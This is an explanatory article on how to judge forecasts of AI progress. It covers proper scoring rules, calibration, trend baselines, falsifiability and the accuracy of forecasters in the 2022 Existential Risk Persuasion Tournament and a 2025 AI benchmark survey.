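# How to judge AI forecasts: trend baselines, track records and predictions that are hard to falsify

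## How forecasts are scored and why some resist scoring

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) range from the best system's score on a test next year to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields. Governments, companies and ordinary readers have to act on such forecasts long before anyone can settle them (decide officially how the question came out). They need to be able to tell good forecasters from bad ones, and to notice when no result could count against a forecast.

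Most of the tools for scoring forecasts come from meteorology, where forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts before Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would game the grading. Working out which forecast a grading scheme favours is often easier than predicting the weather, and a forecaster who does so ends up announcing something he does not believe. Brier's score removes that incentive for forecasts expressed as probabilities.

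### Scoring a probability

Take a yes-or-no question. The forecaster states a probability p that the event will happen, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two, averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones in common use today.)

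The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

log score = log₂ p if the event happens, log₂ (1 − p) if it does not

Differences in log score are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and a forecaster gains one bit by putting twice as much probability on the outcome that occurs. Higher scores are better here, but conventions vary. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also write every score so that higher is better, while most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

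Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose she believes q and states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and since nothing she states can change the last term, she does best by making the first one zero, with p = q.

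The expected log score, q log p + (1 − q) log (1 − p), also peaks at p = q. Many sensible-looking rules don't have this property. One example is scoring forecasts by the absolute gap between p and x, where smaller is better. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected gap of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery find a similar fault in the linear score, which equals the probability placed on the actual outcome.

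The choice between the two proper rules matters most for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but the log score puts the second forecaster 3.3 bits behind. It would put someone who had said 0% infinitely far behind. The Brier score therefore barely separates forecasters on questions about catastrophes, where the whole dispute may be between one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

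### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Brier tabulated a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters knew something about when it would rain, but they were much too sure of it, and Brier advised them to adjust their scale.

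Discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, is separate from calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and one forecaster says 30% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. He is badly calibrated, since his 60% days are always wet, but he gets a better score of 0.16. Anyone who spots the pattern can also correct his forecasts by reading 60% as 100% and 40% as 0%, while a constant 30% can't be corrected this way.

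Calling a forecaster "well calibrated" is weaker praise than it sounds. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they come to 0 or 100%. It depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens, so a forecaster can be very sharp and wrong.

### Baselines and skill

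A Brier score of 0.10 might be very good for forecasts of close elections but poor for forecasts of whether a stable government will survive the week. Judging a score therefore requires a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made on the same questions, such as a flat 50% or the past frequency of such events. For a quantity that changes over time, the no-change baseline keeps it at its present value, and the trend baseline assumes it will keep changing at its recent rate. Simple rules like these can beat people who have thought hard about a question, as a 2022 tournament on existential risk showed.

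The skill score turns the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. A forecaster relying on a climate record that suggested 20% would have scored 0.44, and against that fairer baseline the skill is 0.57.

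Now take a single question. The forecaster says 70% and the baseline says 50%.

| | Forecaster (70%) | Baseline (50%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | skill 0.64 |
| Event happens, log score | −0.51 bits | −1 bit | gain of 0.49 bits |
| No event, Brier score | 0.49 | 0.25 | skill −0.96 |
| No event, log score | −1.74 bits | −1 bit | loss of 0.74 bits |

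A skill of 0.64 is high, but it comes from one question that resolved in her favor, so it is weak evidence of how well she forecasts. If 70% is exactly the right probability, then over many such questions her average Brier score will be 0.21, her skill 0.16, and her gain about 0.12 bits per question.

How impressive a skill score looks also depends on who chose the baseline. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported results from ForecastBench, a running test of how well AI language models forecast real events. Superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model then on the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Measured against a baseline of forecasting 50% on every question, those are skills of 0.68 and 0.60, but that baseline is easy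 to beat. Half of each score came from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the models could see the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. On those questions, its skill would have been close to zero with the market as the baseline.

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. They also caution that dividing by the baseline's score generally makes a proper score improper, so a forecaster can in principle improve her expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from her beliefs. For the Brier score, this advantage fades as independent forecasts accumulate. Subtracting the baseline's score, as in the log-score column of the example, keeps the score proper.

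*Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. One bot ranked 40th among the bots but came first when the comparison with the professionals used only questions both had forecast. Part of the reason was that this comparison left out a question about a music award, on which the bot had given a 1% chance to the song that won. Correlated questions can also distort rankings. Metaculus had asked whether a strain of mpox would reach each of 15 countries, and because the answers are strongly correlated, they provide much less information about skill than answers to 15 unrelated questions would. When Metaculus gave related questions less weight, one bot with over 100 scored forecasts dropped from 18th to 36th.

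### Two uses of a trendline

Many measures of AI capability have risen for years, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat, and a trendline is usually the better baseline. People use trendlines for two purposes, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

Judges sometimes compare a forecast with a trend line to see whether the forecaster knew anything beyond what a straight line through the last few years of data would have predicted. For a fair comparison, the judge has to fit the line using only data that existed on the day of the forecast. The judge also has to put a probability distribution around the line, because a line alone gives no probabilities to score.

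At other times, a judge uses the trend line as an expectation to test whether a new result shows that progress has sped up. The judge can use all the data from before the result, then check how far the result falls outside the usual scatter around the line.

Suppose the best score on a test is 50, has been rising by 10 points a year, and usually falls within 3 points of the trend line. The trend predicts 60 for next year, and the best system then scores 61. A forecaster who said 60 was accurate but showed no skill beyond extending the trend. The result is no surprise, although 11 points in a year may be very fast progress. A sceptic who said 50 did much worse than the trend line, but that error is not evidence of acceleration, because 61 is close to what the trend predicted. A score of 75 would have been a real surprise, and anyone who forecast it would deserve credit for doing better than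 the trend line.

The forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani and colleagues sided with Cowen after fitting a straight line to the best models' scores, which had been improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. The line reaches the top human forecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If AI catches up on that schedule, Cowen's forecast will have been much more accurate than Silver's but barely more accurate than the trend line, and the result won't be evidence that progress has sped up.

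A sudden jump in capabilities would appear as a break in the trend, so Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect such breaks as well as extend the trend. Both uses are vulnerable because whoever draws the trendline can choose where it starts, which systems it includes and whether it is straight or exponential. Metaculus warns that once results are in, somebody can usually find a scoring method that favours the answer they wanted, and asks platforms to commit to a method beforehand. Trendlines carry the same risk, so they should also be chosen before the results are in.

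### What "hard to falsify" means

A forecast can be scored only if its question gets settled. Many predictions about AI never get settled, and their critics call them unfalsifiable, a term from Karl Popper's philosophy. Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so one working machine would refute it. Popper's usual example of a theory that rules out nothing was psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a version in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it. A Freudian can explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, and so could not have ruled out either act.

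A forecast of 70% has trouble meeting that standard because it forbids neither outcome. No single result can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, conceded that "probability hypotheses do not rule out anything observable". A fair coin will come up heads twenty times in a row about once in a million tries, so even that run does not contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Physicists still reject probability hypotheses. Popper called this practical falsification and said that it rests on a decision to treat very improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. He then asked what gives anyone the right to draw that line in a particular place, which he knew was a serious question for his own philosophy.

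Scoring avoids some of this difficulty because it compares a forecast with a rival, so nobody has to declare the forecast refuted. In the worked example, the gain of 0.49 bits means that the forecaster gave the outcome 1.4 times the probability that the baseline did. This is weak evidence, but it accumulates over many questions. At an average gain of 0.12 bits per question, she would need about 36 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in her favour. She could collect that many questions about rainfall, but not about the end of the world.

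How hard a prediction is to falsify is a matter of degree. A prediction is hard to falsify when no result that people can expect to see before they have to decide would count much against it relative to rival predictions. Four separate problems cause this, and a prediction can have any combination of them.

Some forecasts are hard to score because they concern a distant date. Someone who forecasts the state of the world in 2100 will probably never see the score, so a proper scoring rule gives them little reason to be honest. Researchers have partial remedies. If a forecast spreads probability over many possible dates, scoring can begin as the early years pass without the event. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters are rewarded for predicting what other forecasters will say.

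Vague terms make a forecast hard to score even when its date is close. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A layman could take these for the same event, yet the dates are 69 years apart. If a pundit says only that "human-level AI" will come by mid-century, either side will be able to claim it was right. Forecasters can avoid this by operationalising the claim, which means replacing it with conditions that an observer can check, and writing these down as settlement criteria before the result is known. The checkable version is usually narrower than what the pundit had in mind. Even with a shared definition and the same data, Sarma and colleagues find, people still disagree widely about dates.

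A forecast of a one-off event is very hard to judge, even when the event is near and well defined, because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. If someone gives 10% to an event that can happen only once, the outcome will make her look good or bad without showing whether 10% was right. The judge has to rely on her other forecasts and hope that her skill on those carries over.

Forecasts are also hard to score when they include a condition that excuses failure, though such an excuse is reasonable if it can be tested. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 Neptune was found there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Popper's complaint about Marxists, who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival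 of capitalism but gave no new way to test their theory, because they didn't say which acts they meant or what should happen next. By this standard, "AGI by 2030 unless there is a war over Taiwan" is a reasonable forecast, since it lapses if the war comes and counts in full if it doesn't. "AGI by 2030 unless something slows it down" is compatible with any outcome, because if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the forecaster can always say that something slowed it down.

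Warnings are especially hard to score because a forecast can change what it describes. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent and may hasten it, while pessimistic ones may slow it. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that people heeded the warning. This might be true, so a careful forecaster states in advance which precautions would count as heeding it.

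### Why nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI have most of these problems. Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived, so there is no settled forecast of it to grade anyone on. (They disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their report, with people directing, checking and revising it, but this argument is simple enough to judge on its merits.) Older predictions help little, because people made most of them informally, about vague targets, and nobody kept a systematic count. A 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predicted dates found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

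Sarma and colleagues doubt that a forecaster's good record on questions that get resolved carries over to longer-term, vaguer ones. A person may be well calibrated on whether some AI system will pass 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by a given year, and poorly calibrated on when machines will match general human intelligence. Sarma and colleagues show only that nobody has evidence that calibration transfers, not that it fails to. A good short-term record is still worth more than a bad one or none, but we can only guess how much more.

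Agreement between forecasting methods is no substitute for calibration, because a whole field can be wrong at once. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues rate that shared direction as a robust signal and any specific year as a weak one. The shared direction may be less robust than they suggest. They treat the methods as independent, but they also observe that forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can push everyone's errors the same way.

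Most AI researchers have no track record as forecasters, while most superforecasters, who do have one, lack the researchers' technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

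## Forecasters against simple rules in the 2022 risk tournament

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known contest between human forecasters and simple rules, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost twenty years he asked experts to predict political and economic events. Each question had three possible outcomes. One example in the book is whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. The three ratings were supposed to add up to 10, so a rating of 6 meant a probability of 60%.

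Tetlock also worked out how well several mechanical rules would have done. The crudest assumed that the recent past would continue, so if growth had been about 2.5% for some years, it favoured the middle band. Someone who knew how often each outcome had occurred in the past could also just pick the most common one. The most elaborate rules were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which are regressions that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. A very small model of this kind might be

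growth next year = a + b × (growth this year) + c × (interest rate this year)

where a statistician estimates a, b and c from old data. Nobody using the model has to know anything about the country's politics.

The experts made some 28,000 predictions. According to *About this Issue*, from the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the regression models beat the experts by a wide margin. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting bits of information. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs.

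*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that Tetlock co-wrote, says that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. It describes the findings more narrowly, saying that experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields and had trouble beating the base rate when they forecast whether leaders would lose office. People have often taken the findings to mean that expertise is worthless, but in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading of the book" to use it as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit. The experts also lost only narrowly to "more of the same", which is a good forecast in politics because most governments survive most years and growth rates rarely change sharply.

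### The tournament and its baselines

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated the contest with questions about threats to humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, most of them in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

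Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in September 2025.

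FRI compared the participants with a no-change rule and a trend rule. The no-change rule is simple to apply, but there are several ways to extend a trend. Suppose the best score on some test was 10, 14, 22 and then 50 in four successive years. Repeating the latest change gives 78 for the next year, while adding the average of the three changes gives about 63. Someone who thinks the last jump was a fluke could average only the first two changes and forecast 56. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, says only that the rule extrapolated the current trend. It doesn't explain how far back the trend went or how FRI turned the trend line into a forecast that it could score.

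The questions also used different units. Some asked for the probability of an event, others for the price of hydrogen or the tonnes of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, and nobody can average an error in dollars with an error in tonnes. FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely forecasters' scores were spread. The summary does not give the formula, but it converts some of the gaps into percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above the median beats about 84% of the others. This measure ranks forecasters against each other without showing how accurate they were. If everyone's forecasts were nearly the same, a gap of one standard deviation would be a very small difference in accuracy.

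### Who beat whom

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, the distance from the median to the 57th percentile on a bell curve.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, found surprisingly few that compared experts with skilled generalists. The best of these also found a tie, between forecasters and health professionals. The review corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim used the best method of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that Tetlock co-led, and part of the advantage over the analysts came from that method.

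FRI also recruited educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the participants had some relevant knowledge, or at least some skill at forecasting. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of the simple rules.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

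Part of the benefit of combining forecasts is a matter of arithmetic. On any yes-or-no question,

average of the individual Brier scores = Brier score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

If three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.45. Their mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. The mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as people disagree more. The median forecast can score worse, as it does here (30%, scoring 0.49), but it usually helps too, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

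So the large gain from taking the median isn't evidence that the months of discussion improved anyone's judgment. The median also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and on AI most participants erred in the same direction.

### The AI questions

FRI singles out four AI results that surprised the participants. Three were language models' scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (an exam), and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each result. The last column gives the experts' lead in log score, treating each group as a single forecaster.

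| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.5 bits |

The experts did better on all four questions. Their total lead is 6 bits, which would mean odds of about 65 to 1 that their probabilities were better if the questions were unrelated. But the questions are closely related. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all the benchmarks, and probably on the Olympiad too. In the extreme case where the four are really one question asked four times, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is still some evidence for the experts, but it is far from decisive, and they too had thought each of these outcomes less likely than not.

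Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so, which helps explain why the groups tied overall even though the experts did better on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

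On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast, but less accurate where it was slow. The experts may have understood AI better. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, and AI happened to be the technology that advanced quickly. Six questions are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the pattern is a reason to be careful about concluding from the AI results alone that the experts were the better forecasters.

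### What losing to a trend shows

According to FRI, the simple rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A forecaster can score worse than a simple rule on such questions without making a mistake.

If ten unrelated disasters each have exactly a 3% chance of happening before the questions settle, the best possible forecast is 3% for each. The no-change rule gives 0% for each. There is a 74% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case a forecaster who said 3% loses to the rule, with a Brier score of 0.0009 against a perfect 0. If at least one disaster happens, the forecaster beats the rule.

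Her losses are tiny, so on raw Brier scores they would hardly matter beside one bad miss on another question. They could matter much more if the scores are standardised by dividing them by their spread on each question, because the gap between 3% and 0% can then count for as much as a large error elsewhere. Whether this happened in the XPT depends on how FRI standardised the scores.

Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of breaking during the period of a forecast. A cautious forecaster puts the chance of a break at 10%, while a rigid trend rule sets it at 1%. Under a logarithmic score, the forecaster loses 0.14 bits to the rule if the trend continues and gains 3.3 bits on it if the trend breaks. She comes out ahead by an average of 0.21 bits per question, but over ten unrelated questions there is a 35% chance that no trend breaks, and then the rule wins. If all ten questions depend on the same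 trend, that chance rises to 90%.

When trends hold, losing to the trend rule is weak evidence that a forecaster couldn't have anticipated a break. It is better evidence that the forecaster moved away from the trend for reasons that, on average, were not good enough, because anyone forecasting a slow-moving quantity could have copied the rule and tied. Many of those who lost probably started from past data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a long review of the XPT by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that where there was a clear record, both groups used it and largely agreed, and that they split over things that had never happened.

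The AI questions should show how the forecasters did when change was fast, but FRI's summary gives no separate result for the trend rule on those questions. The omission matters because there are two quite different explanations for why the forecasts were too low.

One explanation is that the benchmark trends continued while the forecasters expected them to slow. In that case, the trend rule would have beaten both groups on AI by a lot. Some of their other forecasts fit this explanation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures in a model from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Over five years, Epoch's rates would multiply spending by between 4 and 26, while even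 the superforecasters' highest rate would not double it. For improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, the top of the superforecasters' range was just below the bottom of Epoch's. Teams with low spending forecasts wrote that training costs had been stable for a few years and that the steeper trend could not last. Epoch's figures were estimates too, so the comparison shows that participants expected slower growth than Epoch did, but not who was right.

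The same thing may have happened in a later survey, where the median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* guesses that this was partly because respondents did not extend the benchmark's trend.

The other explanation is that progress sped up beyond the old trend. The trend rule's forecasts would then have been too low as well, and the experts, who gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, may have beaten it. Their near-tie with the superforecasters over all 38 questions would then be rather misleading, because the experts would have done better than the rule exactly where it failed. Both explanations could also be true, but for different benchmarks.

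The Olympiad question doesn't fit either explanation very well. A gold medal is a single event, so there was no series of past medals to extend. A trend rule would have needed a substitute, such as the number of Olympiad problems that AI systems could solve, and its forecast would have depended on which substitute was chosen. The superforecasters' 2.3% was a poor forecast, but better than the 0% that a strict no-change rule would have given.

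Grading people only on the questions where trends broke, which is where human forecasters should be useful, favours whoever predicts breaks most often. Someone who forecast a revolution in every technology in 2022 would score well on the AI questions, and her mistaken forecast about hydrogen would not count. FRI's four AI results have some of this bias, because FRI highlighted them as surprises and the settled questions included other indicators of AI progress. A fairer test would be to choose a subject before the results are in, score every question on it, and compare the forecasters' score with the trend rule's.

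FRI can compare forecasters with simple rules again when the next wave of questions resolves in 2030. These questions include the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, US spending on computer research, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Trends have much more time to change over eight years than over two or three. FRI also wants to see whether accuracy over the longer period is related to people's views on existential risk, because accuracy on the first 38 questions was not.

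## Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead

It is unclear whether participants in the 2022 tournament had ignored the trends in AI benchmarks or the trends had steepened. A later survey by the website AI Digest is easier to interpret, because it gave respondents the current value of each quantity and asked them to forecast its value only a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

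Five questions were about the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025, each on a different benchmark. RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with, 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution, and more than 1 if it beats that solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld tests ordinary computer work such as updating a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Other questions covered AI companies' revenue, public concern about technology and OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were.

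The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The survey defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters of respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

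### The median against no change

The table compares the median forecast with the no-change baseline. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of no change |
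|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Public concern | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

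The median forecast beat the baseline on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It did worse than the baseline on public concern, which respondents expected to rise at least fourfold but which rose only slightly. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number like 1% or 2%.

Some of these wins depend on which starting value the baseline uses. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. If the no-change forecast for SWE-bench Verified is 71.7% rather than 55%, its error falls from 25.9 points to 9.2, which is not much worse than the median forecast's 7.1. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept 71.7% as a starting value because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey allowed only one. The best score they accepted had reached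 62% by the end of December, which would give the baseline an error of 18.9 points.

On FrontierMath, the median forecast was more accurate than the baseline from any starting value and landed within a point of the outcome, but this was partly luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts the sizes of these groups at 138 and 275. Their errors offset each other in the overall median.

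Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake as the second group. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, about what good calibration would produce, but the share for revenue was only 58%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the same people would do in another year, because each question had fewer than 150 valid ranges, all forecasting the same outcome.

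### The median against a trend

A trend baseline is a harder test, but most of these benchmarks were too new to have much of a trend. FrontierMath had been public for less than two months when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and a straight line through those two points would pass 100% within months.

Forecasters had slightly more data for RE-Bench. The first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39, and a new version released about four months later scored 0.61. At that rate, the score would have been about 1.4 at the end of 2025. The median forecast of 1.1 was much closer than this trend to the actual score of 1.13. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than the others did. They seem to have used the trend as a guide rather than simply extending it.

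For OSWorld, whether the median forecast beat the trend depends on whether the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. The best score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. A straight line through those scores gives 43% for the end of 2025, much further from the actual 72.6% than the median forecast of 60%. But the score had doubled in eight months, and continued doubling at that pace gives 69%, which is closer than the median forecast. The score could not have kept doubling for much longer, since it cannot exceed 100%.

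Several reasonable trendlines for revenue give very different forecasts. According to past figures listed in the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $1.7bn in annualised revenue in late 2023, and all three companies had $4.7bn a year later. Repeating that growth gives $13bn, which is further from the outcome of $30.4bn than the median forecast of $16bn. But the figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. Extending each company's trend separately from its own dates gives $18bn for OpenAI, $6bn for Anthropic and a total of about $25bn, which is much closer to the outcome than the median was.

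The second method is arguably better, because it uses the right dates and lets the faster-growing company keep growing faster. But it also relies on a projection for Anthropic's revenue, and it is easier to prefer now that the answer is known. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4bn, and even tripling that gives only $19.2bn. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so the outdated starting value explains only part of the error.

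The survey therefore doesn't clearly show whether people can forecast better than a trend line. Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were probably low only partly because they neglected the trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these might attract scrutiny.

A large crowd may not have been necessary. In early 2025, Metaculus carried the same questions with three to five forecasters on each. Their forecasts included 1.01 for RE-Bench, 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and $19.7bn for revenue. These were closer to the actual results than the survey's median on SWE-bench Verified and revenue, about as close on Cybench and further off on RE-Bench. But the Metaculus forecasters answered later than most of the survey's respondents, so they may have known more.

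### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI found no sign that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, even though progress that year was rapid. The first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. The whole leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

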